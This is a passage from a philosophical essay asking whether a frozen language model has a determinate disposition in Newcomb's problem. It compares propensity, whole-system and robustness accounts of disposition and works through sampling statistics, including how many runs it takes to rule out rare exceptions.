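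MacAskill also argues that most predictors wouldn't, on any natural reading, be running the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where someone is from. The theory would then seem to treat the correlation as a coincidence and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill says that until its defenders explain which correlations count, the theory is a "promissory note" and not yet a decision theory.

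In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that the theory relies on supposing that a fixed function returned something else. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from an impossible assumption of this kind, including that the opaque box is both full and empty. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that the function gives a different output for one problem may still assume that its outputs for other problems stay the same.

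Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for finding these dependencies, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is contradictory, and that a deterministic agent following causal decision theory must also imagine acts she was never going to perform. Other defenders of the theory say that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on computation also needs facts about which computation a physical system carries out. That would mean other views share the problem, but it wouldn't solve it.

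A better reply is available for trained models, and it starts from a suggestion in Schwarz's own critique. He asks why the agent shouldn't suppose something possible instead, namely that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. For a language model, this means supposing that training had produced different weights, with a different p for this context. One can then ask in the ordinary way what else would have been different:

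- A predictor that runs a copy of the weights would have run the different weights, so its forecast would have changed. The same holds for a copy compressed to fewer bits, even though its arithmetic is not identical.
- A predictor that studied a record of the model's earlier replies to the same prompt would have seen different replies.
- A predictor that relies on a rule such as "models from this company take one box" would probably have made the same forecast, unless this model had helped to establish the rule.

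The same reasoning applies to the two calculators. Suppose a predictor's program prints "two" whenever the model would take one box, and the predictor fills the box when it sees "two". Different weights would still have led to different contents, so the notation doesn't matter. It also doesn't matter whether one describes the copies as sharing a function from contexts to probabilities or a function from contexts and seeds to text, since different weights would have changed both.

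The drawback is that the theory becomes advice about which model to train, and causal decision theory largely agrees with it there, as noted earlier. The reply also leaves Schwarz's question about other problems open. Training that raised p for one wording of Newcomb's problem would probably change it for other wordings too, and perhaps for the prisoner's dilemma between copies. We would have to test the model to find out how far the change spreads, because the theory's definition doesn't determine that.

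## Whether a frozen model has one determinate disposition

Asking what kind of agent a model is, as Schwarz suggests, means asking about its dispositions. A thing's disposition is how it would respond to a given stimulus. A glass is fragile because it would break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. If a frozen model has a definite disposition towards Newcomb's problem, there is a definite fact for a predictor to find out before the model chooses.

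The argument that it has one goes as follows:

1. The weights are fixed.
2. Fixed weights fix a function.
3. That function fixes one response to each context.
4. A thing with one response to each context has one determinate disposition.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full about language models. Kovařík and colleagues come close to the first three premises when they reason that source code determines an AI agent's behaviour, but they allow for randomness that a predictor can't foresee. Joshi and colleagues reject the third premise because they think a model has a distribution over replies rather than a single reply. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein leave the conclusion open. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have dispositions to act stable enough for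 beliefs and desires.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true by the definition of "frozen". Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument that uses it to challenge the idea that models have beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence, so a system that stopped learning when its training ended might have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does adapt to evidence within a conversation. Its weights could hold standing representations and its activations temporary ones.

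The second premise is true of the network's arithmetic. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, and describes ChatGPT as an application built around one. A real server may do the arithmetic in any of a few ways, but they all give nearly the same probabilities.

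The third premise doesn't follow from the second, because a function that returns probabilities doesn't return a reply. There are three ways to repair it:

- Treat the probability distribution itself as the response.
- Add the seed and the batch to the context, so that the enlarged input has only one reply.
- Apply the premise only to choices that come out the same whatever the seed and batch.

Each repair leads to a different account of a model's disposition. These accounts roughly match three goals that Joshi and colleagues distinguish for engineers: a stable distribution of outputs, bit-identical outputs, and outputs whose meaning stays the same.

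The fourth premise relies on the simple conditional analysis, which holds that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus exactly when it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard counterexamples. A glass in protective packing wouldn't break if struck, but many philosophers say it is still fragile and the packing only masks this. In another, a device senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time. The dead wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it isn't disposed to.

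Similar things can happen to a language model. If truncation removes every two-box reply, the program always takes one box, but the weights still have a tendency to take two, which the truncation masks. An operator could also install software that swaps in different weights whenever a prompt mentions Newcomb, much as the device changes the wire. In both cases the user sees one response to the prompt, but it is a poor guide to the original weights.

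The fourth premise also reduces many dispositions to one without enough justification. Newcomb's problem can be worded in countless ways, and a model has a separate probability distribution over answers for each wording. A model that always chose the first-listed option, as Gemma 4 did in one of Foster's games, would have one response to each context but would be neither a one-boxer nor a two-boxer.

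Philosophers distinguish canonical dispositions, whose descriptions specify a stimulus and a response, from conventional ones such as fragility, whose names do not. "Takes one box when given this exact prompt" describes a canonical disposition, while "is a one-boxer" describes a conventional one. Calling a model a one-boxer based on its responses to exact prompts requires deciding which prompts count, and the weights don't determine that.

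### The odds as a disposition

On the propensity account, the disposition is a propensity, which determines the probability of each possible outcome but not which one occurs. Charles Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", which he compared to a person's habit. Karl Popper developed a similar idea in 1957 to make sense of probabilities for single events in quantum mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Peirce thought the propensity belonged to the die, while Popper thought it belonged to the whole arrangement for throwing it.

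D. H. Mellor's version of the propensity theory, in his 1971 book *The Matter of Chance*, suits language models especially well. Mellor held that a propensity displays the chance distribution in each trial, not a particular outcome. A coin biased towards heads displays the same bias on every toss, including those that land tails. Similarly, a model that takes one box with probability 0.6 has a single disposition to produce those odds, and it displays that disposition on every run, whichever choice comes out.

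Many analyses of dispositions work for responses that are certain but have trouble with probabilistic ones. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter, 2021) treats both in the same way, by representing a disposition within a network of causes and probabilities. A model that always takes one box needs no separate theory under this analysis, because its response has probability 1.

The strongest reason to accept the propensity account is that p determines the expected payoff under each of the predictor's rules and explains the frequencies that experimenters count. Anyone with a language model's weights can also compute its next-token probabilities in a single pass, and the logits explain why those probabilities have the values they do. This gives less force to the critics' complaint that naming a propensity explains nothing, like saying that opium causes sleep because it has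 a sleep-inducing power.

However, the odds also depend on the temperature, which the weights do not set. Here is the probability of one-boxing for two models that each answer with a single token, out of two possible ones:

| Top-two gap | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 6.91 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

Popper could include the temperature in the arrangement, but then the propensity no longer belongs to the frozen weights alone. Someone who follows Peirce can keep the propensity in the weights by treating it as a disposition with many stimuli. An electron's charge disposes it to experience different forces at different distances from another charge, and this does not make its charge indeterminate. For a one-token answer, the top-two gap corresponds to the charge and the temperature to the distance. A long chain of reasoning has no single such gap,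 but in exact arithmetic the weights still fix a value of p for every temperature.

A harder problem is that sampling tokens from a seed is deterministic, and David Lewis held that in a deterministic world no event has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. Given the seed, a model with p = 0.6 was certain to make the choice it made. Barry Loewer agrees with Lewis if chances are propensities, meaning tendencies of one state to cause another. But he argues that a deterministic theory can still assign probabilities to its starting conditions, as statistical mechanics does when it adds a probability distribution to Newton's laws. For a language model, the seed is the starting condition, and p is the share of seeds that lead to one-boxing.

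This fits what Donald Gillies calls a long-run theory of propensity, in which a propensity belongs to repeatable conditions and appears as a frequency over many repetitions. It doesn't fit a single-case theory, which would give each run its own 0.6 tendency. So the model is determinately disposed to take one box in about 60% of runs with fresh seeds. Once a run's seed is fixed, its probability of taking one box is 0 or 1.

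Not every probability in Newcomb's problem can be a propensity, either. In 1985 Paul Humphreys pointed out that a sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive test has no propensity to have come from a sick patient. Likewise, a model can have a propensity to take one box, but its choice has no propensity to have been preceded by a correct prediction. An evidential reasoner needs the probability that the prediction matches the choice, given that choice. This isn't a disposition of the model, and calculating it requires knowing how the predictor works.

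### A disposition of the whole server

The whole-system account assigns the disposition to everything that produces the reply, including the weights, the decoding settings, the software and the hardware. The stimulus is the context, the seed and the batches that the request passes through. Once all of these are specified, only one reply is possible, and Thinking Machines Lab calls a server deterministic in this sense.

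There are independent reasons to attribute the choice to the whole system. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) separates the bare model, which only predicts sequences, from the dialogue system built around it. The paper denies that a simple question-answering system really has beliefs, but grants that it at least makes sense to speak of a whole system having them. The 2024 follow-up calls it misleading to speak of the beliefs of "a completely passive entity", meaning the bare model. It also seems natural to attribute the choice to the system because the system takes the box, which a file of weights on a disk never does.

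Lewis recommended a similar approach to the packed glass. Instead of saying that it is disposed to break when struck, we can say that it is disposed to break when struck without packing. Describing the stimulus in more detail removes exceptions. For a frozen model, no exceptions remain once the description includes the seed and the batches.

The obvious objection is that nobody who asks how a model responds to a prompt means to count other users' requests in the batch as part of the input. Joshi and colleagues consider whether "same input" should include the hardware and the batch, and adopt the user's view that identical prompts should get identical outputs.

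A defender can reply that a stimulus often includes unstated background conditions. Calling a match flammable means that it would light if struck in ordinary air, even though the speaker doesn't mention oxygen. But this argument depends on having a standard condition to assume, and a busy server has no standard batch. The argument is stronger where the operator has created a standard condition, for example by turning on SGLang's deterministic mode. With the default seed, the context alone then determines the output on a given server.

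A more serious problem is that the whole-system account makes determinacy too easy to achieve. If we specify the exact speed, spin and height of a coin toss, classical physics allows only one result. If that result is heads, the coin and the tosser together have a determinate disposition to produce heads on that exact toss, but we wouldn't call the coin "disposed to land heads". The encyclopedia's entry on dispositions describes a related worry about clauses such as "other things being equal". If such a clause rules out everything that could stop a struck glass from breaking, the analysis reduces to the trivial claim that the glass would break unless it didn't.

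In principle, someone could list a model's choice for every combination of seed and batches. For a prompt with p = 0.6, about 60% of the entries would be one-boxing. Under the propensity account, that proportion is the disposition, so the two accounts can be consistent with all the same facts about the model's behaviour and differ only in which fact counts as the disposition. A predictor can use the individual entries if it has the seed, but otherwise only the proportion.

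### Choices that survive ordinary changes

In everyday speech, a disposition is steady. We would say that someone who nearly always keeps promises is disposed to keep them, but we wouldn't say so of someone who keeps six in ten. On the robustness account, a model is disposed to take one box only if it does so under nearly all ordinary changes of seed, batch and temperature.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's analysis of dispositions supports this approach. They say that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of fully specified cases of the stimulus. A packed glass is still fragile because it would break in enough other cases where something strikes it. The analysis also allows for degrees, so a model with p = 0.9 is more disposed to take one box than a model with p = 0.6, even if neither meets the standard for being disposed outright.

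The robustness account also fits theories that explain beliefs and desires by dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalists as holding that to believe or desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. If a different seed would have reversed a choice, that choice is poor evidence of such a set. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, though they mean instability under small changes to the prompt, not under sampling.

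Some choices may well be this robust. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) reports that models can behave almost deterministically at temperatures above zero, and that many switch between this pattern and more random choices. This casts doubt on a method researchers have used to infer a model's prior assumptions. The method feeds the model's answers back into later questions and treats each answer as a random draw. Varying the starting conditions helps reveal which pattern a model is following, because they usually stop affecting a chain of random draws but may keep affecting a deterministic one.

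Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. They infer a belief from a model's behaviour and use it to predict the model's outputs, and these predictions generally work better for more capable models. This suggests that stronger models may have more robust dispositions, but doesn't establish it. If a model's beliefs make two options equally good, one could predict an even split between them but not any particular choice.

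Because robustness comes in degrees, the account needs a threshold, and any exact figure looks arbitrary. With a threshold of 95%, a model with p = 0.951 has the disposition and a model with p = 0.949 doesn't. The word "fragile" has the same problem but is still useful. Manley and Wasserman hold that the required proportion depends partly on the context in which someone ascribes the disposition. A person choosing a chat assistant can ignore one odd reply in a hundred, while a safety tester may care about one dangerous action in a million.

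Deciding which cases to include and how to weight them is harder. The encyclopedia's entry on dispositions raises this difficulty for Manley and Wasserman, whose cases are infinite in number and vary in importance. Seeds are easier to weight, because a program has a finite number of them and can draw them with equal probability. But we have no comparable basis for weighting temperatures. Suppose a model always takes one box under greedy decoding and does so 60% of the time at T = 1. If half the cases are greedy and the rest are at T = 1, it takes one box in 80% of them. If only a tenth are greedy, it does so in 64%, so it would meet a 75% threshold under the first weighting but not the second.

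A defender must also say whether a new wording counts as an ordinary change. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of unstable answers. One is that each session creates a different agent, so the agent in a poetry session has different desires from the agent in a chess session. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, leads to different behaviour in different sessions.

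Neither reply works well for sampling. If two runs of the same prompt count as different agents whenever they choose differently, then every agent is perfectly stable and nothing can fail the robustness test. A stable goal can explain why answers differ between prompts, but it can explain why they differ between runs of the same prompt only if the answers serve the goal about equally well.

A model may have no disposition towards either choice given the prompt alone, but acquire a nearly settled one as its reasoning is added to the context. Predicting the choice after reading the reasoning is therefore easier than predicting it before the reply begins, as Newcomb's predictor must.

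### Five cases

Applying the accounts to particular models shows how they differ. Suppose each model answers a fixed prompt with a single token, "one" or "both". For the robustness account, let the threshold be 99% and let ordinary temperatures be anything up to 1.

| Case | Propensity account | Whole-system account | Robustness account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, "one" ahead by 7 | One box with p = 1 | One box for every batch | Disposed to take one box |
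| Greedy, "one" ahead by 0.02 | No fixed odds, because they depend on traffic | One box for some batches, both for others | Disposed to neither choice |
| Sampled, p = 0.999 | One box with p = 0.999 | One box for about 999 seeds in 1,000 | Disposed to take one box |
| Sampled, p = 0.6 | One box with p = 0.6 | One box for about 600 seeds in 1,000 | Disposed to neither choice |
| Sampled, p = 0.6 across keys, draws fixed by one secret key | p = 0.6 across keys, but 0 or 1 for the actual key | One choice, because the key is part of the system | Disposed to neither choice, if changing the key is an ordinary change |

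With a gap of 7, all three accounts give the same answer. Rounding shifts are far too small to reverse the order of the tokens, and even sampling at T = 1 would produce "one" 99.9% of the time. A predictor with a copy of this model can forecast its choice without knowing the seed or the batch.

The near-tie is the hardest case for the propensity account. Because the choice varies with traffic on the server, the model might take one box in 90% of runs at night and 30% at midday. The weights and settings don't fix these frequencies, so the model has no exact odds that could be its disposition. The whole-system account handles the near-tie better, because the same batch always gives the same result.

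On the propensity account, a model that samples has an equally determinate disposition whether its probability p of taking one box is 0.6 or 0.999. At p = 0.6 the odds are still exact, and with fresh seeds the model would take one box with nearly the same frequency on a quiet server and a busy one. On the robustness account, only the model with p = 0.999 has a disposition to take one box. Each account captures something true, because a predictor that fills the box with probability p needs the exact odds, while a person who says that a model "would take one box" is claiming more than p = 0.6 can support.

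The model with the secret key is easy to mistake for the greedy model with a wide gap, because it also repeats its choice when given the same prompt, apart from rounding effects. An outsider who has seen one reply can predict all the repeats without the key, but learns little about the weights from them, because another key might have produced the opposite choice.

An experimenter could tell the two models apart by making trivial changes to the last few words of the prompt, because those words help determine the draw. If the changes barely affect the logits, the greedy model would keep choosing one box, while the model with the key would take both boxes in about 40% of the variants.

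### How many runs rule out exceptions

Short tests can't distinguish p = 0.999 from p = 1. If a model takes both boxes with probability q on each independent run, the probability that it never does so in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.001:

| Runs | Probability of seeing no exception |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 480 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

Foster's sample of 480 replies per decision problem would therefore miss an exception that occurs once in 1,000 replies more often than not. The probability of missing it falls to 5% at about 2,995 replies, from n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999). If about 3,000 runs produce no exception, we can say with 95% confidence that the exception rate is no higher than about 0.001.

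If n runs produce no exceptions, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the exception rate at about 3/n. Ruling out exceptions more common than one in a million at that confidence level would take about three million runs. But a single exception under the same prompt and settings proves that p, the probability of the usual behavior, isn't exactly 1.

The formula assumes the runs are independent. If a server gives every request the same seed, or a secret key fixes every draw, 3,000 runs may only repeat one draw, and they would count as a single observation. In a test of greedy decoding, the runs have to cover the batches that occur on the live service, because 3,000 runs on an idle server might all follow the same arithmetic path.

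For a one-token answer, anyone with the weights can calculate p from a single pass, which is better than estimating it from repeated samples. They can also compare the gap between the two most likely tokens with the largest shift that rounding could cause. A commercial model that reasons at length and hides its token probabilities has to be sampled, and testing ten wordings of Newcomb's problem to the 0.001 standard would take about 30,000 replies.
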